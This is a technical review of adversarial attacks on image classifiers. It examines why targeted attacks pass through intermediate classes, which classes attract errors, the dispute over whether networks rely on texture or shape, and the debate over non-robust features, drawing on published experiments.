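Li and colleagues tried to guess an image's original class from its wrong class, using the pairings they had seen in other images. For AlexNet and the fast gradient sign method, the first guess was right 15.8 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell to 10.3 per cent when they required the attack to give its wrong class a probability of at least 60 per cent, and to 8.3 per cent when they required at least 90 per cent. Their explanation is that the attack often can't raise its usual wrong class to such a high probability, so it ends at a different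 one. If so, an image may first enter a related class and then leave it as the attack continues. However, they inferred this from final labels and didn't trace the labels along the way.

### Targets far from the source

Kurakin and colleagues introduced the least-likely class as a target to avoid errors between similar classes. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have few, distinct classes, so almost any wrong label is a clear mistake. ImageNet has so many similar classes that an untargeted attack may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another, which they called an uninteresting error. The least-likely class is the one with the lowest probability on the clean image, and it is usually very different from the true class.

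That choice has a drawback. Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025), in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, point out that the least likely class changes from image to image and may depend on accidental details, such as other objects in the background. They instead chose targets by the meaning of the class names. One of their measures, Wu–Palmer similarity, uses the WordNet tree:

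similarity(a, b) = 2 × depth of the nearest shared ancestor / (depth of a + depth of b)

Two classes at depth 10 have a similarity of 0.9 if their nearest shared ancestor is at depth 9, and 0.1 if it is at depth 1. Many distant pairs get the same value, so it is hard to tell which class is farthest away. The researchers therefore also compared the class names with three models trained on text or on text and images.

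The attacks covered three ImageNet networks and aimed each image at the class least similar to the true one. For each attack, the reported results include how often the label changed and how often it became the target. The difference between these rates is the share of images that ended in a third class. The ranges below cover all three networks and four ways of choosing the target.

| Attack | Label changed (%) | Target reached (%) | Ended in a third class (%) |
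|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method (one step) | 88–95 | 0–4 | 86–95 |
| SPSA (estimates gradients from the network's outputs) | 90–98 | 0–9 | 89–96 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 1–24 | 1–24 | about 0 |
| Iterated attack with momentum | 98–100 | 80–100 | 0–18 |
| Projected gradient descent | 100 | 99–100 | 0–1 |

A single large step towards a distant class thus nearly always landed in some other class. When the target was the most similar class, the step reached it for 4 to 27 per cent of images, but 61 to 87 per cent still ended in a third class. Many of these third classes may not be on the way to the target, because the image might never have been classified as the target however far it moved in that direction.

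Projected gradient descent hardly ever ended in a third class, but it may have passed through one. Its early steps start from nearly the same gradient as the single step, so an image could enter a third class before the attack corrected its direction. If the correction came soon enough, the image could also reach the target directly. We can't tell from the final labels which happened. We can infer even less from the absence of third classes in Carlini and Wagner's attack, where the label changed only when the image reached the target. We would see the same result if the program returned the original image after every failure.

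Attacks that visibly change an image can also produce a wrong class other than the target. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) describes attacks that write a misleading word on a picture to fool CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by finding the class name that fits it best. CLIP often assigns the class that the word names, but in a non-negligible number of cases it assigns a different wrong class.

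### Classes that attract errors

So far the wrong class has depended mainly on the source image, but networks also wrongly assign some classes to many different images, even images with no content. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and co-authors gave networks images of random noise and counted a false positive whenever some class got a probability above 50 per cent. A network trained on MNIST gave false positives for 98.35 per cent of 10,000 noise images. It labelled 45.3 per cent of these false positives "5" and none of them "8". A CIFAR-10 network gave false positives for 93.4 per cent of 1,000 noise images. It labelled 49.7 per cent of them "frog" and none of them airplane, automobile, horse, ship or truck.

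An attack can easily reach a class even if the model never predicts that class on noise. When the same researchers took one gradient step from noise towards "truck", they succeeded every time, as they did with "frog". The frog logit is probably already high on noise, whereas the truck logit must rise steeply when an attack targets it.

Perturbed digits show a similar imbalance. Wei and colleagues applied the untargeted fast gradient sign method to the MNIST test images at a strength of 0.2 and recorded the class predicted for each image. They also ran targeted attacks that changed the most useful pixels one after another. The table gives each digit's share of the untargeted errors, with all source digits weighted equally, and the average success rate when that digit was the target.

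| Digit | Share of untargeted errors (%) | Success as a target (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 18.9 | 66.0 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 44.8 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 19.6 |
| 5 | 24.1 | 19.6 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 5.7 | 38.6 |
| 8 | 29.7 | 47.9 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 15.7 |

Classes 8, 5 and 2 together received 73 per cent of the untargeted errors. The most common wrong label was 8, which the network in the noise experiment never chose. The classes that networks assign to noise may therefore differ from those they assign to perturbed images, but the two experiments used different networks, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

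In the ten-step attack from 1 to 8, the network labelled the image 4 at the ninth step. In the untargeted attack, however, only 1.5 per cent of the 1s became 4s, while 52.4 per cent became 8s. The untargeted error counts would therefore have been a poor guide to the intermediate class in this case. One likely reason is that the targeted attack changed single pixels to full brightness, whereas the sign method shifts many pixels slightly, so the logits changed at different rates under the two attacks.

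It is unclear how much such preferences depend on the data and how much on the particular trained network. When Wei and colleagues trained a network for 10 passes through the training data, the easiest targets were 2, 3 and 8, but after 30 passes they were 2, 4 and 5. Goodfellow and co-authors, however, found considerable agreement between different types of classifier. They made adversarial digits with a deep network and tested a simple linear classifier on them. When both classifiers were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6 per cent of the time. Some of that agreement would arise anyway if both tended to output the same few digits.

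Universal perturbations add the same pattern to every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced them in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) and found that most perturbed images received one of a few dominant labels. A linear classifier would behave the same way, since a fixed perturbation r adds the same amount, w_k·r, to the logit of class k for every image. If that amount is much larger for one class than for all others, the classifier picks that class almost regardless of the image. If several classes have similarly large values, the choice among them depends on the original image.

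The share of perturbed images that CLIP assigns to a single class varies widely between datasets. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) builds universal perturbations without choosing a target class and lists the labels that a large vision-transformer version of CLIP gave to the perturbed images. With the 100 class names of CIFAR-100, 99.2 per cent of the images were labelled "ray". With the ten names of CIFAR-10, 87.6 per cent were labelled "ship" and 8.6 per cent "airplane". On a collection of German traffic signs, 76.0 per cent were labelled as the warning sign for ice. On ImageNet, the most common label was "jay", with 18.0 per cent, followed by "dust jacket", with 3.4 per cent. The share for "jay" is 180 times an equal share among 1,000 classes, but most of the images received other labels.

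The number of classes can't be the whole reason, since CIFAR-100 has ten times as many as CIFAR-10, yet its errors were more concentrated. The available class names probably matter too, because CLIP can only assign labels from the list it is given. A perturbation that moves images towards something like a ray will produce that label only if "ray" is on the list.

Some classes are also much easier to target than others, and this can depend on the type of network. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) uses CLIP to compute perturbations meant to make other networks assign images to a chosen class. On CIFAR-100 images, targeting "bicycle" worked at least 85 per cent of the time on all seven networks tested. Targeting "road" worked only 15 to 27 per cent of the time on the five convolutional networks, but 93.1 and 87.1 per cent on the two vision transformers. Images perturbed towards the same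 target may therefore be more likely to land in a third class, neither the original nor the target, on one type of network than on another.

### Why the best-known examples may mislead

Most untargeted errors go to the clean image's top choices, so an ostrich between a panda and a vulture looks exceptional. But the published examples can't tell us how often the intermediate class is a surprising one, because people chose which examples to show. The Code Words author mentioned the ostrich because it was funny. Wei and colleagues illustrated their method with a successful attack from 1 to 8. Attacks on images of a 1 succeeded most often with 8 as the target, at 97.0 per cent, and least with targets such as 0, at only 0.1 per cent. Fort set out to produce sequences of arbitrary classes, and Kurakin and colleagues picked distant targets to get more interesting mistakes. An attack that turned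 a husky into an airplane by way of a malamute would also have an intermediate class, but it would be a less interesting example.

Ostrich may also be a less surprising intermediate class than it seems. It is only distantly related to panda in WordNet, but it is a bird, like the target class, vulture. The large counts compare the wrong class only with the source class, so they don't show how often a targeted attack first passes through a class related to its target.

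## Do intermediate classes share colour or texture with the image or the target?

One hypothesis is that a third class becomes the network's top prediction because it shares a visible property, such as colour or surface texture, with the source image or the target class. For example, the network may have labelled the panda "ostrich" on the way to "vulture" because pandas and male ostriches are both black and white.

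### What the hypothesis predicts

An intermediate class that resembles the source image should start with a high logit, while the logit of one that resembles the target should rise steeply along with the target's. An ostrich could resemble both, since it shares its colours with the panda and a long, nearly bare neck with many vultures.

The hypothesis predicts that visually similar classes appear more often than their starting logits explain. An experimenter could test this by checking whether, among classes with equal logits on the clean image, those that look more like the target become the top prediction more often during the attack. Similarity to the source image is harder to test this way because it may act entirely through the starting logit. The experimenter would then find no effect, even if colour was the reason the logit started high.

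Removing colour or texture should also change which intermediate class appears. An experimenter could edit the source picture, run the attack again and note the new intermediate class. Repainting the panda's dark patches brown would be a better test than converting the picture to greyscale, since the animal is already black and white. Any edit disturbs the logits a little, so the experiment would also need a control edit that is equally disruptive but leaves the colours unchanged. A gradient attack doesn't use a picture of the target, so removing the target's colours would require training a new network on pictures whose colours are unrelated to their class.

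No published study appears to have run either test on a targeted path. Black-and-white colouring alone also doesn't explain why the ostrich came out ahead of other black-and-white animals in ImageNet, such as zebras, skunks, Dalmatians, magpies and king penguins.

### Wrong classes that look alike

There is better evidence that wrong classes in general can resemble the source. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, compared likeness in meaning with likeness in looks. They attacked four convolutional networks with 10,000 ImageNet photographs that the networks had classified correctly. For meaning, they used Wu–Palmer similarity in the WordNet tree. For looks, they used the network's last layer, which has a list of weights W for each class. The network multiplies these weights by its internal representation of the image to get the class's logit.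 The visual similarity of classes i and j is the cosine of the angle between their weights:

Vis(i, j) = (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) / (‖Wᵢ‖ ‖Wⱼ‖)

In GoogLeNet, about 95 per cent of class pairs score below 0.1 on this measure. Brain coral and jackfruit, which DeepFool made GoogLeNet confuse, score 0.23. Coral is an animal and jackfruit is a fruit, so they have little in common in meaning (their Wu–Palmer similarity is only 0.46), but both have a bumpy, densely patterned surface.

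Classes can be alike in ways other than colour or texture. GoogLeNet also confused yurts with alps, a pair with a visual similarity of 0.137. Mopuri and colleagues point to the sky and landscape in both kinds of photograph and to the similar outlines of a round tent and a mountain. Eggnog and mixing bowls have a similarity of 0.25, probably because photographs of eggnog usually show a bowl or another container.

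Whether the new class resembles the image also depends on the attack. DeepFool changed the label of one mixing bowl to "eggnog", but other attacks on the same picture produced labels such as "wool" and "viaduct", things that look nothing like a bowl. DeepFool stops just past the nearest boundary, and in this study it never pushed the original class below third place. Attacks that go further can move the image past the visually similar classes. If targeted attacks behave the same way, a visually similar third class should be most likely early on the path.

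These results can't show that appearance matters beyond the starting logit. In the jackfruit example, the wrong class had already ranked second on the clean image. The measure makes this likely, because if an image's representation points mostly along Wᵢ, any class whose weights point in a similar direction also gets a high logit. Vis is therefore close to a prediction of which class ranks second, and a high value may reflect any similarity the network has learned, whether or not people can see it. The researchers also picked the examples, and they note that errors between classes with very different meanings are not very common.

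A single picture gives a more direct hint that texture can link distant classes. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports how ResNet-50 classified a close-up of elephant skin. Its top classes were "Indian elephant" with 81.4 per cent, "indri" (a black-and-white lemur) with 10.3 per cent and "black swan" with 8.2 per cent. With no outline in the picture, the network's second and third choices were another mammal and a large bird, both with dark surfaces. If an attack on this picture passed through "black swan", the result would look as odd as the ostrich, even though "black swan" was already the third choice before the attack.

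### Colour and shape inside the network

Another approach is to track simple visual properties inside a network during an attack. In a preliminary experiment, researchers trained a classifier for 36 kinds of fruit and vegetables on top of CLIP's image encoder, a vision transformer. They labelled the pictures with concepts such as "yellow", "sphere" and "ovaloid" (egg-shaped), and trained a linear probe for each concept at each layer. Each probe is a simple classifier that estimates from the network's internal activity whether its concept is present. They then ran an iterated sign attack and recorded the probes' estimates after each step.

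Pushing a picture of a lemon towards "tomato" weakened the "ovaloid" signal and strengthened the "sphere" signal in the last layer. The "sphere" signal did not change in layers 0 or 6. Pushing a lemon towards "banana" left the "yellow" signal constant in all three layers. The attack thus changed the signal for a property that differs between source and target, but not the signal for one they share.

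A constant signal could still help a third class. Another yellow fruit might start with a fairly high logit because of its colour. If the attack lowers the lemon's logit without weakening the evidence for yellow, that fruit may become the top class before the banana does, even if its own logit never rises. The experiment did not test this, since it tracked the concepts and the logits of the intended classes but reported no intermediate class. For lemon to tomato, the published readings cover the two shapes but not yellow or red, which would have been more useful for testing the colour hypothesis.

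The researchers were not sure that each probe measured its concept, and they suspected that the way they had labelled the pictures might explain why "sphere" appeared only in later layers. More robust probes did not improve their checks. They also had to choose the concepts in advance, so they could not have found a pattern they had not labelled.

Concepts and classes also overlap in such a small collection. The researchers mention that "pulp" means little more than "orange or lemon". Similarly, a "sphere" probe may partly detect tomatoes and a few other round foods. Once the attack has made the last layer respond as it does to a tomato, the probe's output will rise whether or not roundness contributed to the attack's success.

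Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, found a similar pattern in ResNet-152. They matched the network's internal units to concepts by comparing the areas where each unit responded strongly with areas that people had labelled, for example, "orange" or "sofa". In an attack from "table lamp" to "studio couch", a unit for orange in an early layer responded less, although the picture had barely changed. In an attack from "airliner" to "seashore", the response to blue stayed strong, as we might expect, since sky and sea share that colour. In a deep layer, the units for lamps and airplanes responded less, while those for sofas and beaches responded more.

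These two examples were chosen for illustration. The method also counts only the top 5 per cent of a unit's responses, so a small change near that cut-off can make an area appear or disappear. Still, both experiments suggest that the largest changes happen in deep layers, where the signals have more to do with objects than with colours.

The changes inside the network may also depend more on the target than on the source. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) breaks the internal effect of a perturbation into components, some of which account for the attack's success. It reports that these components are similar for a given target across different attacks and starting classes. If they also raise the score of a third class, that class should appear on paths to the same target from many different source images. This would be easy to check by attacking pictures of cars, cups and dogs towards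 "vulture". If "ostrich" appeared on many of these paths, the panda's colours would not be the main reason it appears on the panda's path.

### Changing what the picture shows

The probe readings show which signals change together with the label, but not which ones cause the change. A stronger test is to alter a visible property and see whether the label changes. Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019), in *ColorFool*, recoloured selected parts of photographs within ranges that look natural to people, which misled three networks. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) describes successful attacks that change either colour or texture. Both properties can therefore affect the label, but these changes are far larger than the perturbations that changed the label from panda to ostrich.

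Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, tested more specific associations. They used an image generator to design patches that would make ResNet-50 label pictures of bees as flies. Unlike ordinary perturbations, the patches contained shapes people could describe, such as coloured circles. They guessed that the network would label a bee as a fly if there were colourful balls nearby. To test this with a natural object, they pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network had labelled the original photograph "bee" with 55 per cent confidence, but labelled the combined image "fly" with 97 per cent confidence.

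A traffic light does not look much like a fly, and "traffic light" was one of the available classes. The bee may already have produced a high logit for "fly", which the coloured circles then raised enough to make it the highest. The logit for "traffic light" may have been too low for a small pasted picture to raise it above the logit for "fly". If so, a visible property can make a class the top prediction even when people would not associate the two.

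This was a proof of concept and did not measure how often such associations occur. For each pair of classes, Casper and colleagues displayed the six pictures, out of 50, in which the pasted object most increased confidence in the target. For this pair, they tried up to ten natural objects. As a separate baseline, they pasted small pictures of randomly chosen target classes into other photographs, and average confidence in the target was only 0.24 per cent. So adding something that looks like the target is usually not enough to make the network choose it, at least at that size.

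Some unexpected associations may arise because a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) worked out how individual neurons affect CLIP's output through its later layers. Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2 per cent of images, and that effect pointed roughly in one direction. Since CLIP represents images and text in the same space, the researchers could describe the direction as a combination of words or phrases. The description of one neuron included "yacht", "motorhome" and "cabriolet", along with stretch limousines and pinstriped suits.

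They then used these overlaps to mislead CLIP. For a pair of classes, they found words that the relevant neurons linked to the wrong class. A language model wrote scene descriptions that combined these words with the right class, and an image generator turned the descriptions into pictures. The researchers removed pictures that contained the wrong object or lacked the right one. For each remaining picture, CLIP had to choose between the two class names. The table gives the average number of pictures per 100 generated that misled CLIP, with randomly chosen neurons for comparison.

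| Object in the picture | Wrong class | Relevant neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | Automobile | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| Dog | Deer | 22.7 | 0.3 |
| Bird | Frog | 8.0 | 0.3 |
| Ship | Truck | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| Ship | Automobile | 7.0 | 1.3 |

The success rates are mostly low, but they are well above those for random neurons, so the overlaps do affect CLIP's answers. They also suggest that a class could become intermediate without visibly resembling the target. If an attack raises the output of a neuron that supports both the target and an unrelated third class, both logits rise, so the third class could have a steep slope without sharing any colour or texture with the target. Such neurons may exist because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. However, the experiment can't show a third class winning, because CLIP had only two classes to choose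 from.

### The dispute over texture

The main evidence for texture comes from Geirhos and colleagues, who used a style-transfer program to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They showed 1,280 such pictures, from 16 broad classes, to both people and networks. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time, while ResNet-50 chose the texture 77.9 per cent of the time, GoogLeNet 68.8 per cent and AlexNet 57.1 per cent. For the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50's top three classes were the same as for the skin alone: elephant, indri and black swan.

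Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the experiment gave texture an unfair advantage. The texture covered the background as well as the object, and often included colours and bits of outline. A network may also follow the more prominent of two conflicting cues even if it doesn't need that cue to recognise ordinary pictures. They therefore removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs and measured how much of their original accuracy ResNet-50 and people kept.

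| What they removed | How | ResNet-50 (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape | Shuffled large patches | 83 | 97 |
| Local shape | Shuffled smaller patches | 28 | 76 |
| Texture | Smoothed fine detail but kept edges | 80 | 98 |
| Colour | Converted to greyscale | 92 | 100 |

Researchers concluded that ResNet-50 depends mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. Newer training methods reduced this dependence, and a ResNet-50 trained with them kept 62 per cent of its accuracy when local shape was missing.

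Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that the edits were not equally destructive. Shuffling small patches may remove more of what identifies an object than mild smoothing does, and the larger drop in accuracy would then say little about what the network prefers to use. They measured the damage with a fixed set of hand-designed image statistics, which don't depend on the networks under test. For clean and edited images, they computed J, the spread between classes divided by the spread within classes, and defined the damage as

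damage = 1 − J(edited) / J(clean)

Jiang and colleagues blurred pictures and warped the shapes in them. When both edits did equal damage to the pictures, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring, which suggests that they depend more on texture than on shape. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the edits, networks and statistics they chose. Blurring also softens outlines, so it doesn't remove texture alone.

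Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often disagreed about which texture a picture with conflicting cues contained. They also criticise the usual score, which is the share of shape answers among those that match either cue. A network that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 per cent of shapes and 20 per cent of textures.

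More importantly for intermediate classes, the score ignores every answer other than the shape's class or the texture's class. When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet-trained convolutional networks choose from all the classes, the networks chose the shape's class for only 4 per cent of the pictures and the texture's class for 21 per cent, so about three quarters of the answers must have been some other class. Networks therefore often classify a mixture of two classes' visible properties as neither class. But these pictures also look strange to people, so, as with the double exposures along an interpolation, we may learn little from them about invisible perturbations.

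Texture may also play a part in mistakes on ordinary photographs. *Err on the Side of Texture* (Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel, 2024) studied ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that networks misclassify with high confidence. In more than 90 per cent of the photographs, the texture identified was not the usual one for the true class. In up to 60 per cent, it was the usual one for the predicted class.

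The method used to identify textures weakens this result. It compares the network's output for a photograph with its outputs for pure texture images and assigns the closest match. If the network labels a photograph "honeycomb", its output will resemble its output for honeycomb-like textures, so the method will produce some agreement between the assigned texture and the predicted class whatever the photograph shows. When people chose among four textures for each picture, they agreed with the method 61 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance.

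The two sides largely agree only about colour. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks recognised greyscale objects about as well as coloured ones. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, greyscale conversion did the least harm to all ten networks, and the convolutional ones kept 91.5 per cent of their accuracy on average. These results make it less plausible that colour alone explains the intermediate classes, but they don't rule it out. Accuracy depends only on which class the network ranks first, and the intermediate class starts lower in the ranking. A network could still rank "panda" first for a recoloured photograph of a panda while "ostrich" fell from second place to fiftieth.

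### Why a preference for texture does not settle the matter

A network may respond to a tiny perturbation as it would to feathers, even though the perturbation contains nothing like feathers. So even if networks rely heavily on texture in ordinary photographs, the perturbation may not add texture to the image.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that one unit computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights w, and that it responds to feathers. Let a visible feather texture v change a typical pixel by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the cosine between v and w be 0.05. The texture then raises the unit's output by

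w · v = 0.05 × 0.1 × √n × ‖w‖ = 0.005 √n ‖w‖

An attacker can instead add 0.007 · sign(w), which changes every pixel by only 0.007. If the weights follow a normal distribution, the output rises by about

0.8 × 0.007 × √n × ‖w‖ = 0.0056 √n ‖w‖

The perturbation affects this unit slightly more than the feathers do, even though its changes are about a fourteenth as large, and it looks nothing like them. If the two patterns share nothing beyond their effect on the unit, the cosine between them is only about 0.04. The attack succeeds because the perturbation matches the unit's weights much better than a natural texture does. In a real network, the perturbation might work through non-robust features, which don't have to look like fur or feathers.

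Some evidence links texture to small perturbations. *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) reports that adversarially trained models, which learn from perturbed images, are less sensitive to changes of texture. Conversely, a ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary images and images with altered textures withstood small perturbations better than one trained on ordinary images alone. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) finds that adversarially trained networks are more biased towards shape. However, their internal units had no strong bias towards either shape or texture and mostly detected simple, low-level patterns.

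Sensitivity to texture and sensitivity to adversarial perturbations could have a common cause. According to *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, adversarially trained models rely more on coarse patterns than on fine detail. Fur and feather textures consist largely of fine detail, as do many perturbations. A network that relies less on fine detail would therefore be less sensitive to both, even if the perturbations contained no texture.

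## Do perturbations carry features of the class that the model names?

A perturbation that looks like noise to people may still contain patterns that real photographs of a class share. If it does, a network that labels a perturbed panda "ostrich" may have detected something that also helps it recognise ostriches; otherwise, the label is specific to that network. Researchers have investigated this for target classes by training new networks on perturbed images, comparing the labels of different networks, and asking people what they see, but none of them tested intermediate classes.

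### What makes a feature non-robust

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. For two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

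E stands for the average over the data. The feature is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has added the worst allowed perturbation δ to every image:

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second, because an attacker can reverse it.

The second condition is easy to calculate for linear features, as Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, shows. Let a be a direction of length 1 in the space of images, and let σ be the standard deviation of the data along it. The feature is f(x) = a·x/σ, and a perturbation of Euclidean norm ε can change it by at most ε/σ. Hence

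robust usefulness = E[y·f(x)] − ε/σ

Suppose two features each have a usefulness of 0.3 and ε is 0.5. The first has a σ of 10, so its robust usefulness is 0.25, while the second has a σ of 0.1, so its robust usefulness is −4.7. Natural images differ so little along the second feature's direction that even a tiny perturbation is larger than the differences between them.

Goh looked for useful, non-robust features in CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs, using the main directions in which the pictures vary. The least robust directions, which contain fine detail, were also the least useful, so none was both very useful and non-robust. But many weak features can add up to a strong one. If 100 uncorrelated features each have a usefulness of 0.05, their rescaled sum has a usefulness of 0.05 × √100 = 0.5 and is still easy to reverse.

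Goh showed a flaw in the definition with another construction, which mixes a robust, useful feature with a non-robust, useless one. The mixture counts as useful and non-robust, although an attacker changes only its useless part. If a network used such a mixture to recognise ostriches, a perturbation could raise the ostrich logit without adding anything that distinguishes real ostriches from other animals.

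### Training a network on wrong labels

To find out whether perturbations contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on images whose labels looked wrong to people:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Choose a wrong target class t for each training image.
3. Run 100 steps of projected gradient descent towards t, keeping the Euclidean norm of the perturbation within a small limit (0.5 for CIFAR-10).
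4. Label the perturbed image t, so that a picture of a cat may now have the label "deer".
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels only.
6. Test it on clean images with their correct labels.

In one version they chose the target at random. In the other it was always the next class in the list, so the target was "deer" for every cat and "dog" for every deer. They used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as "dog" and "bird".

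| Training images and labels | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Restricted ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed and relabelled, random target | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed and relabelled, next class as target | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would give about 10 and 11 per cent. The last row is the most informative because the visible content of its training images is misleading. A network that learned to call cat-shaped things "deer" would get nearly every clean image wrong. The CIFAR-10 network gave the correct class for 43.7 per cent of clean images and the next class for only 16.2 per cent. The network must therefore have learned mostly from the perturbations, and what it learned also applied to real photographs of the target class.

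Random targets give weaker evidence than next-class targets. An attack towards "deer" may slightly strengthen visible deer-like properties, and a network can learn from these slight changes when the original classes are unrelated to the labels. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect with a linear model that could use only ten robust features. The model classified 23.5 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly after training on the random-target images, but only 6.8 per cent after training on the next-class images, where chance is 10 per cent. Robust features therefore explain some of the success with random targets, but there is no sign that they explain the success with next-class targets.

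Researchers also dispute whether the perturbations are needed. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, so that it still made many mistakes. He then trained a new network on only the 18,768 training images that the first had misclassified, using the first network's wrong predictions as labels. The new network classified 49.7 per cent of the test images correctly, although none of its training images were perturbed and all their labels were wrong. In another experiment, a digit classifier labelled pictures of clothing, and a network trained on those pictures and labels recognised handwritten digits with 91 per cent accuracy.

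Wallace concludes that the labels pass on information about the network that produced them, a process called distillation. For instance, a network may label a horse on grass "frog" because it associates green backgrounds with frogs, and a new network can learn that association from the mistake. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept this description in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, but argue that it supports their case, since a new network could learn something useful about real photographs only if the first network's errors involved useful features.

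### Perturbations without such features

Not all adversarial examples teach a new network anything about the target class. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, starts from the observation that an ordinary attack from "dog" to "airplane" may make the picture bluer, because airplanes usually appear against the sky. To avoid such traces, he trained ten extra networks on the same data and changed the attack so that it minimised

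loss of the attacked network for the target + average loss of the ten others for the true class

The attacked network assigns the resulting image to the target class, while the ten other networks still classify it correctly. Nakkiran then tested how often a newly trained network also gave these images the target label, and repeated the relabelling experiment with the next class as the target. The last two columns of the table show how a network trained on the relabelled images classified clean images.

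| Attack (norm) | Target label on a fresh network (%) | Correct class after relabelled training (%) | Next class after relabelled training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (maximum) | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's (maximum) | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| Ordinary (Euclidean) | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's (Euclidean) | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

All four attacks fooled the original network at least 98.6 per cent of the time. But networks trained on Nakkiran's images learned almost only the visible content, so they classified clean images of cats as "deer". Nakkiran's perturbations raised the target's logit on the original network but contained nothing that a new network could use to recognise the target.

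The results for the ordinary attacks also limit the original finding. With the maximum norm, the new network predicted the misleading next class more often than the correct one, so visible content had more influence than the perturbations. Nakkiran used smaller networks, larger perturbations and ten steps instead of 100, any of which could explain why his results differ from those of Ilyas and colleagues.

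In another experiment, Nakkiran showed that a network can be vulnerable even when the data contain no obvious non-robust feature. He generated images that were almost entirely black or white, with a little pixel noise, and gave a tenth of them the wrong label. A simple linear rule separates the two classes even under very large perturbations. After one pass through the data, the network was robust too. But once it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel could reverse its answer on almost every test image.

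Engstrom and colleagues reply that they claimed only that ordinary attacks exploit useful features, not that all adversarial examples come from such features. They also think Nakkiran's result supports a link between learning and transfer, since a new network neither learned from his perturbations nor was fooled by them. In their own tests, network architectures that learned more from the relabelled images were more likely to be fooled by perturbations made using the original network.

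These experiments show that an ordinary attack usually adds useful features of its target, but the target label alone doesn't prove that it has. Likewise, an intermediate label such as "ostrich" may reflect features in the perturbation that vultures and ostriches share, or the perturbation may merely exploit an oddity of GoogLeNet. In the second case, another network should give the same image a different label.

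The relabelling experiment does not test intermediate classes because it keeps only the final image of each attack and labels it with a class that the experimenter chose. An adapted version could save each image at the step where a third class ranks first, label it with that class, and train a new network on the saved images. However, the experimenter does not choose the third class. It is often one of the original network's highest-ranked classes for the clean image, so the source picture may already contain evidence for it, and a new network could learn from that evidence as Wallace's did. The experiment would need a comparison network trained on the unperturbed pictures with the same third-class labels. It would show that the perturbations added features of the third class only if the network trained on perturbed images outperformed the comparison network.

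### Are the features real?

A feature that helps one kind of network may be of little use to another. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made one set of images containing mainly the features that an ordinary network uses and another containing mainly those that an adversarially trained network uses. They trained networks on each set in four ways. One was the usual method, which uses class labels. The other three use no labels and teach a network to match altered copies of an image, fill in hidden patches or remove noise. They then trained a simple classifier on each network's internal representation and compared its accuracy with the accuracy obtained with natural images.

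On CIFAR-10, a network trained on the non-robust images reached only 43 per cent of the usual accuracy when it learned by matching altered copies, and 31 per cent with the least successful of the four methods. For the robust images, the lowest figure was 79 per cent. Adversarial examples also rarely transferred between networks trained in different ways. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of training. These results suggest that a network may learn non-robust features only because it is trained to separate labelled classes, although the finding that these features help to predict labels still stands.

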